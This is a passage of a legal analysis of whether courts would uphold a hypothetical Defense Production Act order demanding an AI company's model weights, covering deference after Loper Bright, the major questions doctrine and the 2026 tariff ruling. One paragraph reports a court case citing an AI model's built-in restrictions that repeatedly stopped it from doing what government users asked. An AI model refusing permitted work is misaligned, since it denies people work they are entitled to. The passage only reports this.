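*Loper Bright* did not address how far courts should trust the executive's assessment of threats. The main cases on that question are older and never depended on *Chevron*. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), on aid to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court wrote that judges have a marked "lack of competence" in collecting and interpreting evidence about such threats and should respect the government's conclusions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), on security clearances, it held that outsiders cannot reasonably judge what margin of error is acceptable in predicting a risk. The Court relied on *Humanitarian Law Project* in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), when it upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership.

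Questions of this kind include whether a foreign attack took down part of the grid and whether the link to the company's data center is likely to fail. A judge would probably accept the official's answers to both if some evidence supported them.

In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit considered how much evidence an agency needs to support a factual finding. The drone maker DJI had challenged its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had found that DJI was receiving Chinese state assistance, based on a news article about the benefits that go with a status DJI held. The article did not show that DJI had collected any of those benefits, but the court accepted the Pentagon's inference because review of an agency's fact-finding is "highly deferential", as Judge Garcia explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026).

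But DJI won on another finding. The Pentagon had also concluded that the company contributed to China's defense industry, and had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding using arguments from the government's lawyers and material from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court reversed, because judges cannot supply factual reasons that the agency did not give. It let the trial judge examine the classified explanation instead. So an official who wants courts to defer to findings about the grid must record the facts before signing, even if part of the explanation is secret.

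Four days later the same court rejected a general appeal to national security. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on the same list without first showing it the unclassified evidence. Judge Garcia wrote in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the government needed a "particularized" reason to skip that step and had none. The opinion contrasts this with a case in which officials could seize a yacht without notice because its owner might have moved or hidden it. The government could make the same argument about weights, which are much easier to move than a yacht. But that argument would fit poorly with an order that gives the company 72 hours, since the company could move the weights in that time. A grid emergency would be a better reason for haste.

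Courts that defer on facts also assume that the stated reason is the real one. *The Limits of Deference* (McPherson, 2026) describes how the Interior Department stopped work on five offshore wind projects in December 2025 for "reasons of national security". The developers pointed to officials' open hostility to wind power and to how little the department had disclosed, and judges let all five projects go ahead while the cases continued. But a company normally needs a strong showing of bad faith to look behind the official record, and in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court accepted a security explanation for the travel ban despite the President's remarks about Muslims.

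The Supreme Court's 2026 decisions differ on how far courts can review executive decisions. In *Trump v. Cook*, about the attempted removal of a Federal Reserve governor, the Court affirmed that judges can scrutinize a president's stated reasons for signs of pretext, according to Goodman and Morganstein-Foley's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* (2026). A developer that had received threats over its contract terms a few weeks before the grid attack would cite that case. In *Mullin v. Doe*, by contrast, the Court treated the decision to end temporary protection for Haitian and Syrian immigrants as unreviewable, according to Guttentag's *Sanitized and Unreviewable* (2026). But the immigration statute expressly bars review of such decisions. Congress included a similar bar in the DPA's provisions on foreign takeovers but not in those on priorities and allocations.

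Scholars disagree about how much courts will defer to the government in national security cases now that Chevron is gone. Just Security expected only "ripples", because the reasons for deferring in those cases had always been separate from Chevron. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer on matters touching national security. The two views are easier to reconcile if deference on facts is separated from deference on law. In the DJI and Hesai cases, the judges readily accepted the government's factual inferences but were strict about explanation and procedure.

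### When the President signs the order himself

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court interpreted the APA, which governs agencies, and the President is not an agency. The government has used this to argue that the ruling does not limit deference to him. In a brief in a sanctions case, it argued that deference on foreign relations and security "flows from separation-of-powers principles" and not from *Chevron* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

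That argument may protect deference on facts, but it does not restore *Chevron*. *Chevron* was a rule about agencies, and the Supreme Court never applied it to a president's own reading of a statute. If the APA did not apply, a court would follow the older tradition that *Loper Bright* traced to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which judges considered the executive's view of the law but were not bound by it. In any case, the APA applies to the example order because an official signs it using delegated power.

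Recent cases under emergency laws mostly fit that tradition. In the tariff case, the justices interpreted IEEPA without deferring to the President. *Trump v. Illinois* (December 2025) was a preliminary ruling on sending the National Guard to Illinois. The Court decided for itself what Congress meant by "regular forces" and left the deployment blocked.

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the President detain and deport foreign nationals during an invasion, has produced a sharper dispute. The administration has claimed broad deference when the President asserts that an invasion exists, according to the Cato Institute's *The Supreme Court Spurns a Presidential Power Grab*. In 2025, Judge Millett of the D.C. Circuit cited *Loper Bright* when she concluded that courts can interpret the word "invasion" themselves, as Valvo of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation recounts. The Supreme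 Court later threw out the orders in that case because the detainees had brought the wrong kind of claim. Millett's approach would still be useful to an AI company because it separates the meaning of a word like "emergency" from the question of whether the facts fit it.

### How much the government lost

The example order would probably not have qualified for Chevron deference even before 2024. The Supreme Court had largely limited Chevron to rules that agencies made after public comment and to decisions they reached through formal hearings, and a 72-hour order is neither. The Court had also been inconsistent about whether Chevron applied to statutes with criminal penalties, such as the DPA. It had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016.

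So *Loper Bright* changes little for most versions of the order. The words of the Act already cover Version A, so a court wouldn't need a tie-breaker. Version C is legally vulnerable mainly because of the Act's history and its limits on controlling the civilian market, which would have been hard to overcome under *Chevron* too.

The government's main loss from *Loper Bright* is a slower, alternative route to Version B. Under *Chevron*, Commerce could have issued a formal rule, after public comment, declaring that model weights are "materials". A court that found the Act ambiguous might then have had to accept the rule. Today the same rule would serve only as a new argument for that reading. Congress could restore this power by defining materials "as the President may determine", since *Loper Bright* accepts delegations of that kind.

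The D.C. Circuit's September 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* suggests how much the government can still win without Chevron. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic's model Claude from its supply chain under a law aimed at the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. It relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Judge Henderson dissented over the definition of that term.

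The decision may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. For now, the decision shows that a broad definition and a deferential view of the facts can be enough for the government to win.

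Chevron also had an exception for questions of "deep economic and political significance", where the Court expected Congress to delegate power expressly or not at all. If taking a frontier model's weights is such a question, the government would not have received Chevron deference even before Loper Bright, and its bigger problem is that the major questions doctrine requires clear congressional authorization.

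## When a claimed power is a major question

The major questions doctrine applies only if a judge decides that officials are claiming a power so significant and unexpected that Congress would probably have kept the decision for itself. The government then needs more than a plausible reading of the statute. It can therefore defend the example order by arguing either that a demand on one company is not a major question or that Congress clearly authorized the demand in the DPA.

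### The Clean Power Plan

*West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) was the first Supreme Court majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". The case concerned section 111 of the Clean Air Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution from power plants and other fixed sources. The agency identifies the "best system of emission reduction" with a proven record, taking cost and energy needs into account. It then sets the limit at the emissions level plants could reach by using that system.

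Section 111(d) extends this method to existing plants, but only for pollutants that the Act's two main programs do not cover. EPA had used it only a handful of times since 1970 and had always based the limits on ways for a plant to run more cleanly, such as adding a filter.

In October 2015, EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut carbon dioxide mostly by moving electricity production from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar. The plan also included efficiency improvements at coal plants, but EPA expected little from them. EPA set the emission limits so low that no existing coal plant could meet them just by improving its equipment. The owner would have to run the plant less, invest in cleaner generation or buy credits from cleaner producers. EPA projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

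The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The D.C. Circuit threw out the repeal in January 2021, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2022.

Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a shift from coal to other sources could count as a "system" in the dictionary sense, but he wrote that almost anything could, and that without context the word was "an empty vessel". Congress had therefore not clearly authorized EPA to set limits by deciding how much coal the country should burn. The Court did not decide whether section 111 covers only measures at individual plants.

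### The signs of a major question

Roberts gave several reasons for treating the plan as a major question. The stakes were vast, since EPA's own modeling predicted billions of dollars in costs and dozens of plant closures. EPA based the plan on an old, rarely used provision that Congress wrote to fill gaps, and it had never used the provision this way. Congress had repeatedly rejected bills to create a similar trading scheme for carbon. The subject was also partly outside EPA's expertise. In a funding request to Congress, the agency had admitted that predicting trends in electricity transmission and storage took skills it had not traditionally needed.

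Roberts did not explain how many of these signs a case needs or how to weigh them. Justice Gorsuch tried to do so in a concurring opinion that only Justice Alito joined. He wrote that a question can be major if an agency is trying to settle a matter of great political significance, to regulate a significant part of the economy or require billions of dollars in private spending, or to intrude on an area that belongs to state law. He added that this list might not be complete. Gorsuch used the statute's age and the agency's past practice and expertise mainly for the next step, when a judge decides whether Congress spoke clearly, so a company can use the same fact at both steps.

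Justice Kagan, in dissent, disputed that the plan was so big. By the time of the ruling, the power industry had already exceeded the plan's national target without it. This did not persuade the majority, which suggests that the size of the power an agency claims matters more than the effects of one use of it. If so, the government would be less likely to win by arguing that the example order affects only one company.

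### Emergency programs before the Court

The Court had applied the same reasoning to two pandemic measures before *West Virginia*. The first was a ban on many evictions, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed under a 1944 law on disease control. The ban covered about 80 percent of the country and up to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, according to Quimbee's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Court ended it 6–3 in August 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*.

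In *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021), an unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court asked what else the CDC could do under its reading of the law, such as making manufacturers provide free computers so that people could work from home. A developer would quote that passage because the justices evidently thought it absurd to find a power to commandeer products in a general public health law. The government would answer that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make companies supply products, and that companies are paid for what they supply.

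In January 2022, the Court blocked a rule from the federal workplace safety agency that made employers with 100 or more workers require vaccination or weekly testing. The vote was again six to three, and the rule applied to about 84 million people, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. The Court found it "telling" that the agency had never adopted such a measure in its half century.

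But on the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold a vaccine rule for workers at health care institutions that receive Medicare and Medicaid money (Somin 2022). The health department had long set infection-control conditions for those institutions. So an emergency measure with large effects can survive if it resembles what the agency has long done, which makes the ruling a useful precedent for Version A, priority access.

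The student-loan case is the closest of these to the example order, because Congress had written the statute for emergencies. Under a 2003 law, the education secretary could "waive or modify" student-aid rules as the secretary "deems necessary" in connection with a war or national emergency. The Biden administration relied on it for a plan to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Supreme Court ruled against the plan by six votes to three in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The administration had argued that Congress wanted the secretary to have substantial discretion in unforeseen emergencies. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the issue was who had the authority to act, not whether someone should. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had authorized relief for just such an emergency.

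The developer would cite Biden v. Nebraska, the student loan case, as proof that "deems necessary" does not give officials unlimited power. The case does support that point, but less strongly than it seems. The loan plan failed mainly because "modify" means to make modest changes, and the secretary had in effect written a new program. "Deems necessary" did not save the plan because it covered when the secretary could act, and his power to act was still limited to "waive or modify". The Defense Production Act describes what the President can do in much broader terms than "modify".

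### A rule that protects Congress, or a way of reading

The justices in these majorities disagreed on why the doctrine exists. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023) defines such a rule as a presumption against reading a statute a certain way unless Congress clearly required that reading. Courts already use such rules to protect constitutional principles, for example by presuming that new laws do not apply to past conduct.

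Gorsuch argued that the major questions doctrine protects the Constitution's grant of all federal legislative power to Congress. He reasoned that the framers made it hard to pass laws so that new laws would have broad support, and that officials who find sweeping powers in old statutes avoid having to win that support. On this view, a judge may have to reject the government's reading of a statute even if it is slightly better than the company's, because the statute must grant the power clearly.

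Justice Barrett joined the majority in the loan case but wrote separately to reject the idea of a clear-statement rule. She was uneasy that such a rule could make judges choose a worse reading of a statute. In her view, the doctrine is part of reading words in context, including what people know about how Congress usually delegates. *Some Thoughts on Biden v. Nebraska* quotes her explanation that an informed reader would expect Congress to legislate on "important subjects" and delegate only "the details".

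Barrett's example, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* reproduces, is a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip fits the literal instruction, but most people would think the babysitter had gone too far. Barrett added that the answer could change if the parent had left park tickets on the counter, or if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before. So on her account, Congress doesn't need to spell out a power if the circumstances make it clear enough.

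Kagan rejected the doctrine itself. In *West Virginia*, she argued that the earlier cases involved ordinary interpretation. In each, an agency had strayed outside its expertise and its claim had clashed with other parts of the statute. Neither was true of EPA, she wrote, so the Court was overriding broad words that Congress had chosen on purpose. Legislators write broadly because they know they cannot foresee every problem and want officials to be able to deal with new ones. She also insisted that "a broad term is not the same thing as a 'vague' one", since a broad term can cover a lot and still be clear.

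Neither Gorsuch's account nor Barrett's has won a majority. In *West Virginia*, Roberts relied on both the separation of powers and a practical view of what Congress intends, which is compatible with either account. Shugerman (2023) notes that in the loan case Roberts did not explain the doctrine's interpretive basis. The February 2026 tariff ruling did not settle which account is right, because only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*.

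### How significant is the example order?

Version A is hard to present as a major question. Some customers would wait longer for answers and the company would lose some revenue, but agencies routinely impose such delays on other suppliers.

For Versions B and C, the company would first point to the money at stake. Investors value the leading AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and much of that value depends on nobody else having the weights. But in the earlier cases, the Court looked at the costs a policy would impose and the number of people it would reach, not at what the regulated companies were worth, so the company would have to show how much value the order would destroy. That is fairly easy for Version C, sole government custody, because the company loses the product. Under Version B, the government gets a copy but the company keeps selling access, so its loss depends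 largely on whether the government's copy leaks or competes with its own service.

The government would reply that the order affects one company, not an industry. One copy of one model looks small next to 84 million workers or $430 billion in debt. This is probably the government's best argument that the doctrine does not apply.

But the company has a good answer in *West Virginia*. EPA had promised to limit the shift away from coal to what was affordable and safe for the grid. Roberts thought this promise only confirmed how much power the agency was claiming, and he pointed out that on EPA's view it could go on to force coal plants to close. A judge could apply the same reasoning to model weights. If they are "materials", officials could presumably demand every developer's weights, and perhaps a drug company's manufacturing process or a chip company's designs. The government would need a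 limiting principle, and its best one is that the DPA requires a national defense need. That is a weak limit, because the statute leaves the judgment of need largely to the President.

The company could also argue that the demand is politically significant. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 drew objections from senators, and people openly debate whether the government should nationalize AI companies. This argument helps more with Version C than with Version B. Gorsuch's remaining trigger, intrusion on state law, adds little, because overriding state trade secret protection for one company is a much smaller intrusion than suspending landlord and tenant law across most of the country.

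### An old statute in regular use

The company can argue that the DPA, enacted in 1950, was not written with AI in mind. But in *West Virginia*, the Court objected because EPA had found a sweeping power in a little-used gap-filling provision, not merely because the statute was old. Section 101 of the DPA is the opposite, because compelling production for national defense is the Act's main purpose and Congress has renewed the Act many times.

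The government's position is stronger under the priorities power, which agencies use routinely, than under the little-used allocations power. For Version B, the government would prefer the allocations power because it lets the President set conditions, but relying on it would make the order look much more like the Clean Power Plan. For Version C, the government has little choice but to use the allocations power, since demanding that the company give up its own copy has almost nothing to do with filling an order first.

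No recorded DPA order has demanded a company's core intellectual property, and that is the AI company's strongest point on past practice. The Court has long treated the failure to use a power as evidence that officials never had it. But that inference works only if officials would have been "alert to exercise" the power, as Justice Frankfurter wrote in a 1941 case that Roberts quoted. Frontier model weights have existed for only a few years, so the lack of earlier demands for them is weak evidence. The lack of demands for similar property, such as valuable formulas, designs and source code, is stronger evidence because companies have had these for as long as the DPA has existed.

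A Commerce regulation also helps the company, because it lets suppliers refuse to sell products they make only for their own use. Gorsuch gave weight to the Food and Drug Administration's decades of denying that it could regulate cigarettes. The Commerce rule is a milder admission, because it also lets Commerce override the refusal. Some defense orders are secret, so the government may know of precedents that the company does not. Past practice favors the government on Version A and, unless the government can produce such a precedent, the company on Versions B and C.

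### What Congress has refused

EPA's plan resembled bills that Congress had considered and rejected. The company would cite Congress's debate over renewing the DPA, including H.R. 7688, the proposed long-term replacement. This is one of its weaker arguments, because Congress has not voted down a proposal to let the government take model weights, and a pending bill is little evidence of what lawmakers meant in 1950. Kagan would give no weight even to rejected bills, because a later Congress cannot change what an earlier one enacted. Gorsuch answered that the Court uses failed bills only to decide whether a question is major, not to decide what the statute means. On that view, the current debate is some evidence that the question is politically important.

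The company has better evidence in the fact that Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. The eviction case is a close parallel, because Congress had extended the ban once and then declined to extend it again, and the Court counted that against the CDC. Like the wording of the Act, the lapse of the requisition power is strong evidence against Version C but only moderate evidence against Version B.

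### Expertise

The government has a strong claim to expertise in Versions A and B. Defense officials are qualified to judge what the military needs, and they already use AI models on classified networks. The claim would be stronger for an order to help restore the power grid if the Energy Department supported it, but even without that support, the order would be less unusual than the CDC regulating rent.

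Under Version C, by contrast, officials who bar a private company from keeping or selling its model are deciding what AI products American businesses and consumers can have. That resembles EPA deciding how much coal power the country should use, and defense procurement officials have no special expertise in choosing which AI products should be available.

Under Gorsuch's approach, the government wouldn't win on expertise alone. He listed cases in which the Court applied the doctrine to agencies working in their own field, including a 1980 case about a workplace safety agency's regulation of a carcinogen. But Kagan treats a mismatch with the agency's expertise as one of the two main reasons to reject a claimed power. So the government's expertise would matter most to the justices who are already skeptical of the doctrine.

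### Whether an order to one company can qualify

The Supreme Court has never decided whether an order to a single company can raise a major question under the modern doctrine. Its cases under that doctrine have concerned rules and programs that covered whole industries or millions of people, but nothing in *West Virginia* limits the doctrine to general rules.

Two cases suggest that an order to a few named companies could raise a major question if the government claims a broad power to issue it. Justice Gorsuch traced the doctrine to an 1897 decision about the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had ordered a group of named railroads to charge no more than certain rates. The Court considered whether the Commission had the power to set rates at all, called that power one of "supreme delicacy and importance", and refused to infer it from uncertain language.

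In the other case, *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit threw out a license for one company to store nuclear waste in Texas. The court thought the statutes already ruled out the license, and it called waste disposal a major question only as a backup argument. The Supreme Court reversed in 2025 because the challengers were not entitled to court review, and it did not discuss the doctrine. The case also involved a license that the company wanted rather than a command.

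So the company would be asking the court to extend the doctrine, though modestly. A judge who wanted to avoid the issue could find the best reading of the DPA, as *Loper Bright* requires, and rule on that basis.

### Three answers on the delivered copy

The competing accounts of the doctrine matter most if a judge treats the order as a major question. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The major questions doctrine at a crossroads* explains that Barrett thinks the doctrine should mainly help judges choose between plausible readings of an ambiguous text, while Gorsuch thinks it can constrain even broad statutes. Because the DPA is broad, it is a good test of this difference.

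Under Gorsuch's approach, the company would probably win on Version B. Congress clearly gave the President power to compel companies, but it did not clearly say that he could make one hand over something it has never sold. Gorsuch warned against relying on broad or general language, and against using an old statute about one problem to solve a different one. The government's best reply is that, as he conceded, Congress sometimes writes statutes that apply to situations nobody foresaw. A general mobilization law is more likely than most to be such a statute, but the government would still lack a clear statement about the weights.

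The result under Barrett's approach is harder to predict. The government would argue that Congress passed the DPA in wartime to let the President direct private industry, so a reader should expect it to grant large powers. The company would answer that Congress once gave the President a requisition power and later ended it. Both points are fair, and they would leave the judge with much the same close question as the Act's text alone, where the company has the slightly stronger case.

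Kagan's approach gives the government its best chance. Defense officials would be acting within their field, and Congress chose broad words like "materials" on purpose. But Kagan also asks whether a claimed power conflicts with the rest of the statute. The company could argue that this one does, pointing to the loss of the requisition power and the limits Congress placed on controlling the civilian market.

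The choice of theory makes little difference to the other versions. Version A should survive under all three theories. Even if a judge thought it raised a major question, Congress clearly gave the President power to put government orders first. Version C probably fails under all three because it clashes with the history and limits of the Act, and Kagan could reach that result without the doctrine.

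The government would also argue that the doctrine does not apply to emergencies or national security, where Congress usually means to give the President wide discretion. The loan case makes that argument hard to defend for emergencies in general, and the justices disagreed in the tariff case about whether the doctrine applies to national security.

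## What the tariff cases settled about emergency powers

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (20 February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). An AI company fighting the example order would cite the ruling to show that an emergency does not let a President find new powers in an old statute. The government would reply that only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine and that the case was about taxes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Both points are correct, so the votes on each part of the ruling matter as much as the result.

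### The tariffs and the two lawsuits

IEEPA applies once the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then "regulate", "prohibit" or otherwise control dealings in property in which a foreign party has an interest, including its "importation". The Act does not mention tariffs, and no President had used it to impose them before 2025.

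On 1 February 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and announced tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. On 2 April, he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all trading partners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) recounts. He then changed the rates many times. Within about a week, the April tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34 to 125 percent, bringing the total on most of them to 145 percent.

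Five small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court, in what became *V.O.S. Selections*. Two other small businesses, including Learning Resources, sued in the federal district court in Washington. Congress gave the trade court exclusive jurisdiction over suits against the government that arise out of a law "providing for" tariffs, but the district judge kept the Learning Resources case, reasoning that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs and so is not such a law.

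The trade court ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025, and the district judge did the same a day later. On 29 August, the full Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, agreed, 7–4, that the tariffs were unlawful. The majority objected that they were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of those seven judges also concluded that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs at all. Judge Taranto, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress had knowingly given the President broad emergency authority over foreign property, and that this authority naturally went beyond what ordinary tariff laws allow.

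The Supreme Court took both cases in September and heard them together on 5 November. It affirmed the *V.O.S. Selections* ruling but ordered the district court to dismiss the Learning Resources suit, because the two companies should have filed it in the trade court. That court had jurisdiction because the President's orders had changed the official tariff schedule, and Congress treats such changes as part of the law on tariffs. The ruling is named after Learning Resources, but the Court could decide the challenge only because others had sued in the trade court. The rule on tariff suits would not apply to an AI company, but a developer with 72 hours to comply would not have time to correct a similar mistake.

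The lower courts paused their own rulings during the appeals, so the government kept collecting the tariffs. It took in more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review, and the Supreme Court did not address refunds. The government can repay money with interest. But if a court paused its ruling against Version B, the delivered copy, the government would have the weights throughout the appeal, and no refund could restore the company's exclusive control.

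### Counting the votes

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion in numbered parts, and different justices joined different parts. Only the parts with six votes bind lower courts.

| Part | What Roberts wrote | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| I and II-A-1 | The background, and the point that tariffs are taxes, a power the Constitution gives to Congress | Six: Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
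| II-A-2 | The major questions doctrine applies, with no exception for emergency statutes or for the foreign side of tariffs | Three: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| II-B | "Regulate … importation" does not include tariffs | Six: the same six as Part I |
| III | The conclusion, which again requires clear authorization from Congress | Three: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |

In the part of his opinion that decided the case, Roberts accepted that "regulate" is a broad word but found that it does not usually include taxing. Many federal laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one where the power to regulate included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it. IEEPA also applies "regulate" to both imports and exports. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government's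 reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

The government had also argued that a President who can ban imports must be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. Roberts answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in IEEPA, because they raise revenue. He added that no President had found this power in the Act for half a century, which he considered strong evidence against it. Six justices joined all of this reasoning, which did not depend on the major questions doctrine.

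The majority ruled that the tariffs were unlawful even if drug smuggling and trade deficits were genuine emergencies, a question it did not decide. The government had claimed that courts could not review the President's declarations. An AI company could similarly accept that the grid attack was an emergency and argue only about what the DPA allows.

In the part of the opinion on major questions, which got three votes, Roberts stressed how much was at stake. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and had valued related trade deals at up to $15 trillion. Both sums were far larger than the $430 billion in the student-loan case. Roberts also compared IEEPA with the laws that do authorize tariffs, which use words such as "duty" and cap the rate, limit the duration or require an investigation first.

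Roberts then rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. He worried that Presidents would use emergencies as a pretext for taking power from Congress, and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in effect, including one declared over the Iran hostage crisis more than forty years ago.

Only a plurality joined that passage, so it does not bind lower courts. But Roberts noted that the government had made nearly the same argument in the student-loan case, *Biden v. Nebraska*, and lost. Six justices joined the *Nebraska* opinion, including all three who dissented in the tariff case. The company should therefore rely on *Nebraska* to argue that emergency laws get no special treatment, and cite the tariff ruling as support.

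### Why the majority split

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. She noted that IEEPA lists nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing, such as "transfer" and "importation". Combining them gives 99 possible powers, and none of the 98 that were not in dispute raises revenue. She added that if IEEPA allowed tariffs, any President could escape the limits in every other tariff law just by identifying a foreign threat. All eight Presidents who held office between 1977 and 2024 used those other laws when they wanted tariffs.

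Justice Jackson wrote separately that the Court should also have consulted the congressional committee reports on the bill. The 1977 Senate report described the provision as a power "to control or freeze property transactions" involving a foreign interest, which is quite different from taxing imports. Most of her colleagues give such reports little or no weight, but a lawyer for the AI company would have good reason to look up what the committees wrote in the early 1950s about the DPA's lapsed requisition power.

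Justice Gorsuch devoted much of his 46-page concurrence to criticizing his colleagues. He accused Justice Kagan of inconsistency because she had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases on vaccines, evictions, power plants and student loans, but was now, in his view, applying the major questions doctrine without admitting it. She replied that different statutes delegate different amounts of power, and that she still did not accept the doctrine.

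Gorsuch also argued that the doctrine is much older than its critics think, and two of his examples involve seizures of private property. In *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786), Parliament had given a company of English cutlers broad authority over its members, and the company used it to seize some badly made forks. The judges held that a power to confiscate property had to be expressly granted. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), a minister had ordered the seizure of a writer's papers. Lord Camden ruled the seizure unlawful and said that such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive". The AI company would surely quote both cases, since the government would also be claiming its property under general language.

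Gorsuch's other main worry was that Congress may never recover a power once the courts let a President have it. A President can veto any bill that would take the power back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers. This argument is weaker for the DPA because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, so Congress can end them without passing a bill. But letting the Act lapse would not make the government delete a copy of the weights it already had.

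Justice Barrett joined all of Roberts's opinion and wrote four pages defending her own account of the doctrine against Gorsuch. If Congress may lawfully give the President a power and the natural reading of the statute is that it did, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" She thought they might disagree only about how clear Congress has to be. As she understood him, Gorsuch wanted precise words for every major power, while she would accept less obvious clues.

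Gorsuch doubted that common sense alone could explain the doctrine. He pointed out that the amusement park trip in Barrett's babysitter example is plainly fun, so the parent's words alone do not rule it out. People object because the babysitter is acting on someone else's authority, and they would not object if the children's other parent took them. Gorsuch concluded that the doctrine rests on a rule about delegated power, not on how people ordinarily use words.

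### The dissents

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the tariffs were clearly lawful. Dictionaries define "regulate" as to control or to adjust by rule, and tariffs do both to imports. He relied even more on events just before Congress passed IEEPA. In 1971, President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports, and his lawyers defended it under an earlier law that used the words "regulate … importation". An appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975. Two years later, Congress put the same words into IEEPA, so Kavanaugh thought any informed person would have understood them to include tariffs.

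The majority answered that one cautious ruling from a specialized court had not settled the phrase's meaning. Congress has renewed the DPA many times, so a government lawyer might similarly argue that it approved the broad readings that agencies and at least one appeals court had adopted. After the tariff ruling, the lawyer would have to show something close to a judicial consensus, and courts have reached no such consensus on whether the DPA covers a product that a company has never sold.

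Kavanaugh also found it strange that a President could block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. He predicted that the ruling might not matter much in practice, because other statutes allow tariffs and the President had in effect "checked the wrong statutory box".

He wrote that the major questions doctrine did not help the challengers because the text and history gave the President clear authorization and, independently, because the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. He did not dispute that the tariffs had major economic and political significance.

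Justice Thomas joined that dissent and argued separately that the only power the Constitution bars Congress from delegating is its "core legislative power", the power to make rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property. He regards importing goods as a privilege that the government may grant or withhold, so he thinks Congress can let the President set tariffs. Gorsuch objected that the Constitution calls all of Congress's listed powers legislative, without distinguishing core powers from the rest.

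Thomas voted for the President, but his theory could help an AI company. An order forcing an American company to give up valuable property or face prosecution looks much more like a deprivation of property than a tariff does. Thomas also put the regulation of commerce between the states among the powers Congress cannot delegate. The government would reply that he put raising and supporting armies among the powers Congress can delegate, and cited a 1791 law that let President Washington raise 2,000 troops at his discretion. Thomas did not discuss compelled supply, which has features of both categories.

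### Did the ruling weaken the doctrine?

The law professor Ronald Levin argues in The Regulatory Review that the major questions doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. Roberts never suggested that he would have ruled differently in the tariff cases without the doctrine, and Kagan reached the same result without it for essentially the same reasons. Levin also thinks Barrett has retreated from the doctrine. If it is only ordinary interpretation, as she now describes it, he considers her support for it "nominal at best". He does not expect the Court to abandon the doctrine openly.

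There is a good case for the opposite view, much of it from the dissent. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of the major questions doctrine and described it as a thumb on the scale against the executive. Thomas and Alito joined him, and with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, six justices still accept the doctrine in some form. Gorsuch would count all nine, because he thinks Kagan and the two justices who joined her now apply it under another name.

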